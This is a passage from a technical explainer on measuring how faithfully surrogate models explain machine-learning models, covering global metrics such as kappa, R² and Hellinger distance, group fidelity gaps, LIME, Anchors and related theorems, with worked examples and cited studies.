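| Agreement on the model's 950 approvals | 100% | 95.8% |
| Agreement on the model's 50 rejections | 0% | 80% |
| Share of the surrogate's rejections that match the model's | no rejections | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two sets of decisions would reach by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

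κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

p_e is the agreement expected if the surrogate's decisions were shuffled at random among the applicants. Surrogate B approves 92% of applicants and the model approves 95%, so after shuffling, both would approve the same applicant 0.92 × 0.95 = 87.4% of the time and both would reject the same applicant 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.4% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 87.8%, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.878) ÷ (1 − 0.878), or about 0.59. For surrogate A, chance agreement is 95%, the same as its observed agreement, so kappa is 0.

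Kappa is still a single number, so it doesn't show which decisions a surrogate gets wrong. It can also be low when agreement is high. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) traces this paradox to very unequal class sizes. If a model and a surrogate each rejected 10 of 1,000 applicants, but only 5 of the same ones, they would agree on 99% of decisions, but kappa would be about 0.49. Whether the surrogate is good enough depends on how much the rejections matter.

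Agreement within each class is easier to interpret. Dembinsky and colleagues cite Moradi and Samwald (2021), who calculated fidelity this way for unbalanced data. These figures can still mislead if they leave out the surrogate's false alarms. Surrogate B's agreement averages 88% over the two classes, but the model approves half the people it rejects, so its rejection rules would give readers a distorted idea of whom the model rejects. The F1 score combines the share of the model's rejections that the surrogate finds (80%) with the share of the surrogate's rejections that match the model's (50%), and gives surrogate B 0.62. The score would be different for approvals, so researchers need to state which class they scored.

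Another option is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which uses all four combinations of the model's and surrogate's decisions. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) recommends it for surrogates with yes-or-no outputs. Surrogate B scores 0.61. The formula gives no value for surrogate A because it never rejects anyone, but people usually record a 0.

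The same problem arises in work on neuron explanations, which describe the inputs that activate one unit of a network. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) used two tests to check whether various scores fall when an explanation gets worse. Plain accuracy failed both, because most inputs neither activate the unit nor contain the described feature, and these inputs largely determine the score. Precision (the share of predicted activations that really occur) favoured descriptions that were too specific. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the two classes, failed the test that added extra labels.

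### Numerical outputs and probabilities

For numerical outputs, the distance between the two models is often measured by the root mean square error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared difference between their outputs. RMSE has the same units as the output, so it is easy to interpret for one model, but it can't be used to compare a surrogate of a model that predicts house prices with a surrogate of one that predicts temperatures.

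R² removes the units by comparing the surrogate's errors with the spread of the original model's outputs. If f(x) is the original's output, g(x) the surrogate's, and f̄ the original's average output, then

R² = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² ÷ Σ(f(x) − f̄)²

A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the original model's average output scores 0. *ϕ-Table* (2025), which summarises a complex model as a table of linear coefficients, reports fidelity this way and advises readers to treat the coefficients as a more limited summary when fidelity is low.

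Because R² pools the errors over all cases, it can be close to 1 even if the surrogate is badly wrong about the one case that matters. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) proves this for surrogates that engineers use to pick the best design from a pool. For example, if half of 1,000 designs have a true value of 1 and half have 0, a surrogate might predict all of them correctly except for one worthless design, to which it assigns 1.1. Its R² would be 0.995, but an engineer who chose the design with the highest prediction would get the worthless one. R² can also be far below zero for a surrogate that puts all the designs in the right order, such as one that added 10 to every true value.

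Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, instead use relative error. They divide each difference between the two models' outputs by the larger output (ignoring signs), average the results and subtract the average from 1. This makes small differences look large when the outputs are near zero. A surrogate that predicts a risk of 2% where the original predicts 1% has an error of 50%, while predicting 51% instead of 50% gives an error of about 2%.

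If only the order of the outputs matters, a rank correlation may be enough. *Petal-X* (2024) used one to evaluate linear surrogates of SCORE2, a formula for the risk of cardiovascular disease, with separate surrogates for men and women. To decide what level of fidelity was acceptable, it compared the surrogates with the existing SCORE2 charts, which are themselves simplifications of the formula. Few papers offer a practical benchmark like this. However, a rank correlation can't show whether the risk figures themselves are right, because it would remain perfect even if a surrogate gave every patient half the risk that SCORE2 does.

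For classifiers that output probabilities, researchers can compare the probabilities instead of the final labels. *ExplainReduce* (2025) uses the squared Hellinger distance, which for class probabilities p and q is

½ Σ(√p − √q)²

It is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the two models put all their probability on different classes. Suppose the lender's model gives an applicant a 51% probability of approval. If one surrogate gives 49% and another gives 99%, only the second produces the same label. Yet the distance is about 0.0002 for the first and 0.22 for the second. Counting labels rewards the surrogate with the much worse estimate. On the other hand, the distance alone doesn't show whether a decision changed, and its average can hide errors on a rare class just as the plain count can. (*ExplainReduce* calls this average "fidelity", so a lower fidelity is better there, as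 the paper itself remarks.)

### Additive surrogates

Distances between numerical outputs are the natural way to score an additive surrogate, which adds up one contribution from each feature:

g(x) = h₀ + h₁(x₁) + h₂(x₂) + …

Each h can be plotted as a curve, such as the contribution of blood pressure at every level. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, trained such surrogates to minimise the squared difference from a neural network's outputs. For classifiers, they matched the logits, the unbounded scores that a network converts into probabilities. They reported fidelity as RMSE, alongside the surrogate's accuracy on the original task.

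Tan and colleagues compared their surrogates with curves they built from three other explanation methods. On all five datasets, the surrogates were closer than the curves to the main network, which had two layers of 512 hidden units. On a loan-scoring dataset, the surrogate's RMSE was about 1.7, against 3.9 to 5.9 for the other methods. This is good evidence that training a surrogate to match a network works better than averaging other kinds of explanation.

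The surrogates could still be far from the network in absolute terms. For bicycle rentals, the additive surrogate's predictions had an RMSE of 0.92 against the network's predictions, more than twice the network's own RMSE of 0.38 against the true values. A much smaller network with eight hidden units was easier to imitate, with a surrogate RMSE of 0.64, but it was also less accurate.

A likely reason for such gaps is interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. Tan and colleagues studied this with artificial functions whose correct curves they knew. When the function was additive, the RMSE between surrogate and network was 0.07 to 0.08. After they added three interactions, it rose to 0.35. One of these was the product x₁x₂, which did not affect the curve for x₂ because x₁ was equally likely to be positive or negative, so the product averaged zero at every value of x₂.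 A reader could not detect the interaction from the curves, but the higher RMSE showed that the surrogate was missing something.

Their results also show that two measures can disagree. One of the rival methods, which builds its curves from gradients, had an RMSE of 35.4 on a dataset where the others scored between about 1 and 3. Sixteen extremely large gradients caused the high error. The same curves still ranked the test cases fairly well by their true class, because a few extreme predictions have little effect on a ranking.

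Additive surrogates can include terms for pairs of features, but this makes their graphs harder to read. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) chooses the pairs by distilling a large model pretrained on tabular data. One of its experiments tests only fidelity. The researchers replaced the correct labels with the outputs of a decision tree, then checked how well the pretrained model and an additive model recovered the tree's decisions as its depth increased from 1 to 10. The pretrained model came closer at every depth.

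### Choosing the inputs

Each of these scores is an average over some input distribution, and the choice of distribution can change the score substantially. The surrogate that always outputs "no" for Craven's five-input network has 75% fidelity over all 32 input combinations. In a population where x1 is always present and the other inputs are as likely to be present as absent, its fidelity would be 50%. If x1 were always absent, it would be 100%, because the network never outputs "yes" without x1.

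Overall fidelity and kappa can move in opposite directions. Suppose the lender's model rejected half of a new set of applicants, and surrogate B still agreed with it on 95.8% of approvals and 80% of rejections. The surrogate's overall fidelity would fall from 95% to 88%, but its kappa would rise from 0.59 to 0.76.

The distribution also affects how a surrogate is built. Trepan draws each feature separately, so it may invent patients with combinations of age, symptoms and test results that never occur together. The tree then uses some of its limited nodes to imitate the network's behaviour on such patients. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) reduces this problem by fitting a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the training data, which preserves some of the relationships between features. Its algorithm samples new cases directly from the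 region that each leaf covers. An earlier method, "born-again trees", generated cases for the whole population and discarded those outside the leaf, so it had few left for the deeper leaves.

Bastani and colleagues scored the finished trees on real held-out cases. They used F1 for two-class problems, the share of matching outputs for problems with more classes, and mean squared error for numeric outputs. Their trees had higher fidelity than those from CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm, on all 12 combinations of dataset and model they tested. The margins in F1 ranged from 0.003 on a skin-disease dataset to 0.082 on a prostate-cancer dataset with only 97 patients.

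They also proved that, as the number of sampled cases grows, the tree approaches the one their procedure would build with unlimited data. This guarantee covers sampling error but not fidelity, because a 31-node tree may still be too small to imitate the model well, however many cases the algorithm samples.

Repeating the extraction gives some idea of the sampling error. With 20,000 sampled cases, two trees extracted from the same diabetes model had the same test at 67% of corresponding nodes on average, compared with 25% for born-again trees. A fidelity score applies to one tree, and a second run on the same model may produce a noticeably different tree.

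### Fidelity gaps between groups

A surrogate can also have high average fidelity but match the model poorly for part of the population. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises researchers to flag regions where a global surrogate is unreliable, and these regions may correspond to groups of people. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested for this by calculating fidelity separately for groups defined by sex or race.

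The study used four datasets: income in a population survey, whether law students passed the bar exam, deaths in intensive care, and reoffending by defendants. For each dataset, the original models were a neural network and a logistic regression, both trained on half the data. The explanations were trained on another 30% and tuned on 10%, and everything was tested on the last 10%. The global surrogates were a small decision tree and an additive model.

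Balagopalan and colleagues measured gaps in two ways. One is the shortfall of the worst-served group, which is the average fidelity over everyone minus the fidelity for that group. The other is the mean difference in fidelity between pairs of groups. These are the results for surrogates of the neural networks, in percentage points of matching labels:

| Dataset | Groups | Shortfall, additive model | Shortfall, tree | Mean difference, additive model | Mean difference, tree |
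| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 2 (sex) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Bar exam | 5 (race) | 13.5 | 11.5 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 2 (sex) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 2 (race) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

The bar-exam gaps are large, but most of the others are small. Gaps were generally smaller for the logistic regressions, which are simpler to imitate. These results show that a serious gap is possible, not that it is typical. A surrogate's average fidelity does not reveal whether it has such a gap. If 90% of students belonged to groups with 96.5% fidelity and the rest to a group with 81.5%, the average would still be 95%. However, the group with the lowest fidelity was not always a minority.

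A fidelity gap between groups can mislead someone who uses the surrogate to check whether the original model is fair. Demographic parity, a common fairness test, compares the share of each group that receives a favourable decision. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the surrogate's parity gap differs from the model's by exactly the difference between the groups in the surrogate's average signed error. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 60% of women, but its surrogate approves 60% of men and 50% of women. The surrogate then shows a 10-point disparity that the model doesn't have. Because the errors are signed, wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out, so a surrogate could reproduce the model's parity gap exactly and still disagree with it about many individuals.

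Balancing the training data by repeating examples from the smaller groups until all groups were the same size left most of the trees' gaps in place, and with one model it made the gap substantially larger. Making the original model fairer had mixed effects. For the bar-exam tree, the mean difference in matching labels fell from 7.4 points to 0.8, but the gap in AUROC, a measure of how well the surrogate ranks cases, rose from 5.8 points to 7.0. Whether the problem appears to shrink or grow can therefore depend on which measure is reported.

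To estimate the practical harm, Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a law-school admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. Larger fidelity gaps led to larger differences in the quality of decisions about men and women, and they estimate that these gaps could lead to wrong decisions on over 200 of 60,000 applications a year. They took their figures for how people respond to explanations from a study of a different task, so the estimate is mainly an illustration.

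Explanations with equal fidelity may not serve everyone equally well. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that groups can differ in their ability to understand an explanation and act on it, even when the attributions are equally good.

### A fidelity estimate for each leaf

Fidelity can be estimated separately for each leaf of a surrogate tree, rather than once for the whole tree. The simplest estimate is the share of a leaf's training cases to which the original model gives the same label as the leaf. This tends to be too high, because the algorithm chose the tree's splits to make it agree with the model on those same cases.

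Johansson, Löfström and Ståhl (2022), in *Well-Calibrated Rule Extractors*, corrected the tree's estimates with a third of the training data, which they had set aside so that neither the network nor the tree learned from it. The network labeled these cases. They then used Venn-Abers prediction, which tries both possible network outputs, "yes" and "no", for each new case. Each time, it adds the case, with that output, to the set-aside data and fits a rising step function that converts the tree's estimates into observed frequencies. The two results form the ends of an interval for how likely the network is to give the tree's answer. A wide interval means there were few similar cases to learn from.

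On 25 two-class datasets, the uncorrected estimates were too high by 6 percentage points on average, and by 19 points in the worst case, a dataset of sonar signals. The correction reduced the average calibration error, the typical distance between estimated and actual fidelity, from 0.064 to 0.018. It slightly increased the error on three datasets where the original estimates were already close. (The paper's text lists two exceptions, but its table shows three.) The correction did not make the trees more faithful, with average fidelity at 88% either way, but it lets readers see where to trust them.

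Johansson and colleagues illustrate this with a network that predicts whether a molecule will inhibit a liver enzyme, a common concern in drug development. The network has over 91,000 adjustable numbers. Three of the extracted tree's leaves correspond to these rules:

- If the molecule's logP (a measure of how readily it dissolves in fat rather than water) is at most 1.2, the network predicts no inhibition. Estimated fidelity is 96% to 100%.
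- If logP is above 4.1 and the molecule meets four conditions on its structure, the network predicts inhibition. Estimated fidelity is 93% to 99.5%.
- If logP is above 2.5 and a certain share of the carbon atoms, between 47% and 56%, have only single bonds, the tree is indecisive. Estimated fidelity is 45% to 66%.

A chemist could compare the first two rules with what is known about the enzyme, and would know not to draw conclusions from the third. A single average fidelity for the whole tree would not have distinguished between the three rules.

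The intervals still don't show whether fidelity differs between groups. Each describes the average case with a given estimate, so a group of people scattered across many leaves could have below-average fidelity in every one. Someone concerned about a particular group would need to measure its fidelity directly. The intervals are also reliable only if new cases resemble the set-aside ones.

### Recent practice

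Many recent papers on rule extraction still report the share of matching labels. *CORTEX* (2025) compares six rule-based methods on correctness, fidelity and rule length, which is close to the 1995 list of criteria. *RCProb* (2026), which condenses large collections of trees into short rule lists, also counts matching labels, even though it scores accuracy with a version of F1 that gives every class equal weight. It checks each rule separately by comparing the rule's probability with how often the rule holds on new cases.

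Some papers infer fidelity from accuracy instead of comparing the two models' outputs. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) presents the high accuracy of its extracted rules as demonstrating high fidelity. In its best configuration, the network was right on 96.3% of cases and the rules on 94%. If both figures come from the same test cases, fidelity could be anywhere from 90.3%, if the two never made a mistake on the same case, to 97.7%, if the rules copied all of the network's mistakes. This range is narrow only because both models are nearly always right.

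In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra send patient data to 32 models that predict death or disability after a stroke, and see only their predictions. Its task included writing a surrogate for each model, in the form of a formula that reproduced the model's output. Liu and Yang fixed the scoring rules in advance and tested the formulas on patients who had entered the trial later than those used for training.

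The formulas had a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a standard surrogate specified by an analyst. Liu and Yang also report the mean absolute difference in log-odds, the scale on which the models add up evidence. It was 0.126 for the language model's formulas and 0.186 for the analyst's surrogate. For a patient with a risk near 50%, a difference of 0.126 is about 3 percentage points. Neural networks were the hardest to imitate. Their mean R² was still 0.941, but the difference in log-odds was 0.269, or nearly 7 points for the same patient.

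Liu and Yang tested the language model's ability to find faults separately from R². They planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as an underestimated risk for a small group of patients, and checked whether the language model reported it. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 attempts. But it also reported many other problems, and 60% of the reports that a program could check failed a comparison with the flawed model's average behaviour. Most of the reports that failed described real but small irregularities. A high fidelity score for the formula therefore didn't guarantee that the accompanying list of problems was reliable.

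The language model's formulas were also longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with the analyst's 42. About 25 of the language model's terms were products of two features, which are hard to interpret one at a time. A longer formula can usually follow a model more closely, so the difference in R² doesn't show that the language model would have written the better explanation if both had to be short enough for people to read.

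## How is fidelity measured for the explanation of one prediction?

Researchers usually score a local surrogate by generating inputs near the one they want to explain and comparing the surrogate's outputs on them with the original model's. Most of the formulas are the same as for a global surrogate. But researchers must also decide how near the inputs should be, which is difficult because that choice affects both the score and the explanation.

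### Why a smaller region is easier to imitate

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes a three-way trade-off between complexity, fidelity and coverage. A global surrogate has to cover every input, so it usually has to be more complex, for example by using a deeper tree, to reach higher fidelity. Reducing coverage makes high fidelity easier to reach. The boundary between two classes may wind through the input space, but a short stretch of it is often nearly straight, so a linear formula can follow it.

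In one of Poyiadzi and colleagues' toy examples, a global tree with five levels and seven leaves matched the original model on 92% of inputs. They argue that, on a small region, a tree of the same size could match the model at least as well, or a smaller tree could match it equally well. However, a surrogate that is accurate only in a tiny region isn't much use for understanding cases outside it. If two surrogates are equally simple and equally faithful in their own regions, Poyiadzi and colleagues prefer the one with higher coverage.

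Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted local surrogates to a neural network that separated two interlocking crescents of points. They drew circles of four sizes around one input, sampled 2,000 points from each circle, and fitted a logistic regression to the network's outputs on each sample. The surrogates' agreement with the network improved as the circles shrank, then levelled off. The coefficient of the first feature was positive for the largest circle and negative for the smaller ones, so two readers could draw opposite conclusions about that feature from surrogates of the same prediction. They suggest letting people explore a range of radii instead of fixing one in advance.

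### How LIME works

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. To explain one prediction, it goes through five steps:

1. Describe the input in terms that people can understand. For a text, this is a list of its words, each marked as present or absent. For an image, it is a list of patches of similar pixels.
2. Make altered copies of the input by removing random words or greying out random patches.
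3. Query the original model on each copy and record its output, such as the probability that a review is positive.
4. Give each copy z a weight that depends on its distance D from the original input x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²). The kernel width σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear formula with at most K features. LIME selects the features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, then finds their weights by least squares.

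The explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the original model, z′ is the present-or-absent description of the copy z, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For texts, Ribeiro and colleagues limit g to K words by setting Ω to zero if g uses K words or fewer and to infinity otherwise. L measures infidelity, so judging LIME by its fit is circular in the way that worries Dembinsky and colleagues.

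A two-word text is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose a classifier gives "not bad" a 90% probability of being positive, "bad" alone 10%, "not" alone 30%, and an empty text 50%. If all four copies have the same weight, the best linear formula is

0.25 + 0.3 × (not) + 0.1 × (bad)

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. The formula gives "bad" a positive weight, although the classifier treats the word on its own as strongly negative. It also predicts 65% for the original phrase instead of 90%. Its R² is only 0.29, because a sum of separate contributions can't express the fact that the two words reverse each other's meaning.

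Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest estimating the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. The choice of features can also rule out a good explanation. A list of patches can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", because the model is responding to a colour that runs through the whole image.

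For their own test of faithfulness, they trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words mattered. They then counted how many of those words each explanation contained, rather than how many outputs matched. LIME found over 90% of the important words on average for both kinds of model. This is good evidence that LIME can pick out the right features of a simple model, but it doesn't test whether the weights are right, or how well LIME does on models too complex to check.

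### Many slopes with the same score

A high R² doesn't guarantee that the weights are right either, even in a problem with one feature. Suppose the original model is f(x) = x³ and someone wants to explain its output at x = 0. A local surrogate fits a straight line to evenly spaced points between −w and w. The best line passes through the origin, and least squares gives its slope as

slope = mean of x⁴ ÷ mean of x² = (w⁴ ÷ 5) ÷ (w² ÷ 3) = 0.6w²

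The share of the variation that the line accounts for is

R² = slope² × mean of x² ÷ mean of x⁶ = 0.36w⁴ × (w² ÷ 3) ÷ (w⁶ ÷ 7) = 0.84

The w cancels out, so R² is 0.84 for every window, while the slope can take any positive value.

| Half-width w | Slope of the line | R² | RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 0.84 | 1.21 |

The derivative of x³ at 0 is 0, so none of these slopes matches the rate at which the output changes at that input. A flat line would have the correct slope, but its R² would be 0 in every window because it always predicts the average output. Choosing the line with the highest R² would therefore never give the derivative.

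RMSE does change with the window, but it is almost automatically lowest in the narrowest one. The output barely varies in a very small window, so even a poor line has a small error there.

At most other points on the curve, narrowing the window works as Poyiadzi and colleagues describe. At x = 1, for example, where the derivative is 3, reducing w from 1 to 0.1 raises R² from 0.84 to 0.997 and lowers the fitted slope from 3.6 to 3.006. Narrowing the window around 0 doesn't make the curve any straighter, because it has the same shape there at every scale.

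Each slope in the table is a correct answer to a different question. The derivative describes how the output responds to a tiny change in x, and the slope of 2.4 describes the general trend among inputs up to 2 units away. R² measures how well a line fits the chosen window, so it can't show which question a reader wanted answered.

In practice, people treat a good fit as evidence about the coefficients. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, averages local R² over all test cases and takes a high value to mean that the coefficients represent the model's local behaviour well. It also repeats each explanation ten times to check that the coefficients are stable. Neither check would reveal the problem with x³, since repeated runs at w = 2 would still produce slopes near 2.4.

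### The neighbourhood decides what the explanation means

A second paper by the same team, *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021), compares where six methods get their information about a prediction. It argues that the neighbourhood determines what an explanation means, yet the methods have no agreed definition of "local".

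For tables of numbers, LIME samples points around the input and gives closer points more weight. GSLS samples around the nearest point that the model puts in the other class, so its surrogate describes the nearest part of the decision boundary. PALEX replaces some of the input's values with values from the training data. KernelSHAP, based on a game theory rule for dividing a payoff among players, fixes some features at their actual values and estimates the model's average output as the others vary.

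These differences can produce contradictory explanations. Poyiadzi and colleagues used LIME and KernelSHAP, with their standard settings, to explain one income prediction by a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) and got conflicting results. They point out that a practitioner cannot choose between the two without first deciding what the explanation is for. A customer who was refused credit may want to know how they differ from similar customers who were accepted, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination.

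Even within a single method, LIME, the kernel width can vary. The default is three-quarters of the square root of the number of features, as *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) notes, so it doesn't depend on the shape of the model or on the user's question. *Regional Explanations* (2026) varied the width on a German credit dataset with 1,000 cases and 20 features, and found that small changes could alter LIME's coefficients considerably. The width can't be tuned to match the correct answer, because nobody knows a feature's true local importance in a real model.

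### Local explanation as function approximation

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain these disagreements mathematically. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and several based on derivatives, fit a linear model to the original model around an input. The methods differ in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

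The x³ model shows how closely related some of these methods are. C-LIME, a variant of LIME, samples points from a normal distribution centered on the input and fits a line to the model's outputs at those points. SmoothGrad averages the model's derivative over such points. At x = 0, both give a slope of 3σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the distribution. Vanilla Gradients takes the derivative at the input itself, which is 0 here. The other two methods approach Vanilla Gradients as σ shrinks to zero.

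Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any model in the simple class can achieve over all inputs. If an explanation's error is at most ε throughout its own neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least d.

By the definition of d, every simple model has an error of at least d at some input, so its maximum error is at least d in any neighbourhood containing that input. For x³ between −2 and 2, the best line is 3x, which is wrong by up to 2, so d = 2. The line that fits best between −1 and 1 has a slope of 0.6 and is wrong by at most 0.4 there, but at x = 2 it predicts 1.2 instead of 8.

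The theorem has two conditions:

- The measure of error must be zero only when the two models agree throughout the neighbourhood.
- The original model must lie outside the simple class. If it is itself linear, d is zero and one explanation can be exactly right everywhere.

The theorem shows that the best explanation of a prediction can't be identified until someone specifies the neighbourhood. It is weaker than its name suggests, because it doesn't show that two reasonable neighbourhoods must have different best explanations. The second neighbourhood may be far from the explained input, where a local explanation was never meant to apply.

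Han and colleagues propose that a method should be chosen only if, at minimum, it recovers the original model when that model belongs to the simple class. With continuous inputs, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients meet this requirement, but the version of LIME that switches features on and off does not. For the model f(x) = 2x at x = 5, the first two give 2, the model's coefficient, while LIME gives 10, the feature's contribution to this output. Both numbers are useful, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will misunderstand the model.

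The type of alteration also affects which method scores best, so a result from one type of test may not hold for another. Han and colleagues explained 100 of a neural network's predictions of life expectancy, then altered the features that each method had ranked as unimportant, either by setting them to zero or by adding random noise. If the ranking is good, the prediction should stay almost the same. LIME, KernelSHAP and three similar methods did best with zeros, while SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best with noise.

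Han and colleagues also note that, as far as they know, LIME implementations do not set aside any altered copies for testing, so a score on those copies may overstate fidelity.

### Rules that state where they apply

A linear formula doesn't show which other inputs it applies to, so Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) replaced LIME's formula with an if-then rule in *Anchors*. An anchor is a set of conditions that is nearly sufficient for the model's prediction, such as "if the text contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". They report each rule's coverage and precision. Precision is the share of inputs meeting the conditions that get the same prediction as the explained input.

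The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, querying the model on altered inputs to estimate each candidate rule's precision. It looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach 95% precision with high probability. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the default implementation for text looks for the shortest rule instead, because shorter rules tend to have higher coverage.

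Craven's five-input network shows how precision and coverage trade off. Over its 32 input combinations, the rule "x1 and x2 present, x5 absent" has 100% precision and 12.5% coverage. Dropping the condition on x5 doubles the coverage to 25% but lowers the precision to 75%, so the shorter rule would not qualify as an anchor.

Precision resembles soundness, since both concern whether the explanation's claims are true, and coverage resembles completeness. But precision compares only outputs, so a rule with perfect precision can still be unsound in Kulesza and colleagues' sense, as Craven's three rules are. Coverage counts only the inputs a rule applies to, so a rule could apply to every input and still be incomplete because it leaves out where the model's data came from or how the model combines its features. Unlike soundness and completeness, precision and coverage also depend on an input distribution.

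The two groups also have opposite priorities. Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to give up soundness before completeness, while Ribeiro and colleagues fix precision at a high level and accept whatever coverage remains. In tests with nine combinations of dataset and model, the average anchor had a precision of 93% to 99.7% but applied to only 1% to 29% of cases. Applying LIME's formulas to every case gave a precision of 66% to 81%.

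Ribeiro and colleagues tested both kinds of explanation with 26 people who had studied machine learning. Participants saw an explanation of one prediction, then predicted the model's output for new cases or answered "I don't know". Precision here is the share of their attempted predictions that were correct.

| Task | Precision, LIME | Precision, anchor | Cases attempted, LIME | Cases attempted, anchor |
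| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 68.3% | 100.0% | 89.2% | 43.1% |
| Rearrest | 98.1% | 97.8% | 55.4% | 24.6% |
| Questions about image 1 | 57.5% | 93.0% | 71.5% | 31.9% |
| Questions about image 2 | 76.3% | 98.9% | 54.2% | 27.3% |

People with anchors were faster and better at recognising when they didn't know the answer, but they attempted far fewer predictions. Multiplying the two figures for the income task suggests that people with LIME predicted roughly 61% of all cases correctly and 28% incorrectly, while people with anchors predicted 43% correctly and none incorrectly. LIME users also got more cases right overall in the other three tasks. Anchors are therefore better where a wrong belief about the model would be harmful, but their advantage is less clear where people need some idea of what the model will do in most cases.

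Anchors become long and specific near a decision boundary. A model gave one person a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of the person's twelve attributes. Such a rule correctly suggests that the prediction is fragile, but it applies to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that LIME may be more useful in such cases.

### Faithful but uninformative explanations

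A local explanation can be perfectly faithful without adding any information. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an "explanation" that merely repeats the prediction. This explanation depends on the model and the input and is never wrong.

A stricter proposed test starts from everything already known about the model. This knowledge, together with the model's prediction, narrows down the set of functions that the model could be. An explanation is informative if learning it leaves a less complex set, where a set's complexity is how well its functions can fit random labels.

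A derivative passes this test if the model is known to be linear, because the prediction and the derivative then determine the whole function. It fails if the model could be any differentiable function, because a function with the right slope at one point could take almost any values elsewhere. Anchors are informative for decision trees of small depth but not for decision trees in general.

Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are meaningless unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or for the explanation's stability around the input. "Meaningless" is strong, because the result assumes the model could be almost anything, and people often have good reason to expect a smoother one. But the remedy fits the x³ example. Almost any curve is compatible with a slope of 0.6, but adding that the line is accurate to within 0.4 between −1 and 1 rules out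 many of them.

### Recent tests of local fidelity

Several recent papers propose more flexible surrogates to improve on LIME's fidelity. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* measured local RMSE for three types of classifier and found significantly lower errors for its own method, HF-LIME, than for LIME on every dataset. The closer fit may make the explanations harder to read, as with the longer formulas in Liu and Yang's study.

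*ABLE* (2025) tests the fidelity of its surrogates at five neighbourhood radii, from 0.2 to 1.0, and with different numbers of sampled points. This is more useful than a score at one default setting because it shows how much the result depends on the choice of region.

Explanations can be stable over a wide region without being faithful to the model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured how similar the explanations of neighbouring inputs remained as more distant neighbours were included. Linear surrogates stayed the most consistent but had poor local fidelity. The paper attributes their apparent robustness to rigidity, since an inflexible surrogate gives similar explanations whether or not the original model behaves similarly.

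A surrogate can also fit its neighbourhood well on average and still be wrong about the one prediction it is supposed to explain, as the formula for "not bad" was. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, found that LIME systematically had this fault. Their methods require the surrogate to reproduce the model's output exactly at the explained input. LIME doesn't have this constraint, so it sometimes achieved a lower average error.

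Koriche and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Fidelity error is the average squared difference between the surrogate and the model in the neighbourhood. Relevance error measures how much the model's outputs differ among inputs to which the surrogate gives the same value as the explained input. For yes-or-no decisions, relevance error is the chance that the model gives a different decision for a case that the explanation treats as equivalent, which is similar to one minus an anchor's precision.

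Relevance error is closer to what a reader cares about, but minimising it is computationally intractable for neural networks. Koriche and colleagues prove that, for surrogates with k features that match the explained prediction,

relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

A larger σ in this formula means a tighter neighbourhood, because each changed feature makes a copy e^σ times less likely. With two features and σ = 2, the relevance error is at most 1.29 times the fidelity error. With σ = 0, all combinations of features are equally likely, and the factor rises to 4 for two features and 32 for five. Low fidelity error is therefore a much better guarantee of low relevance error when the explanation is short and the neighbourhood is tight. In the paper's experiments, both of its methods had consistently lower relevance error than LIME.

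### Local fidelity for language models

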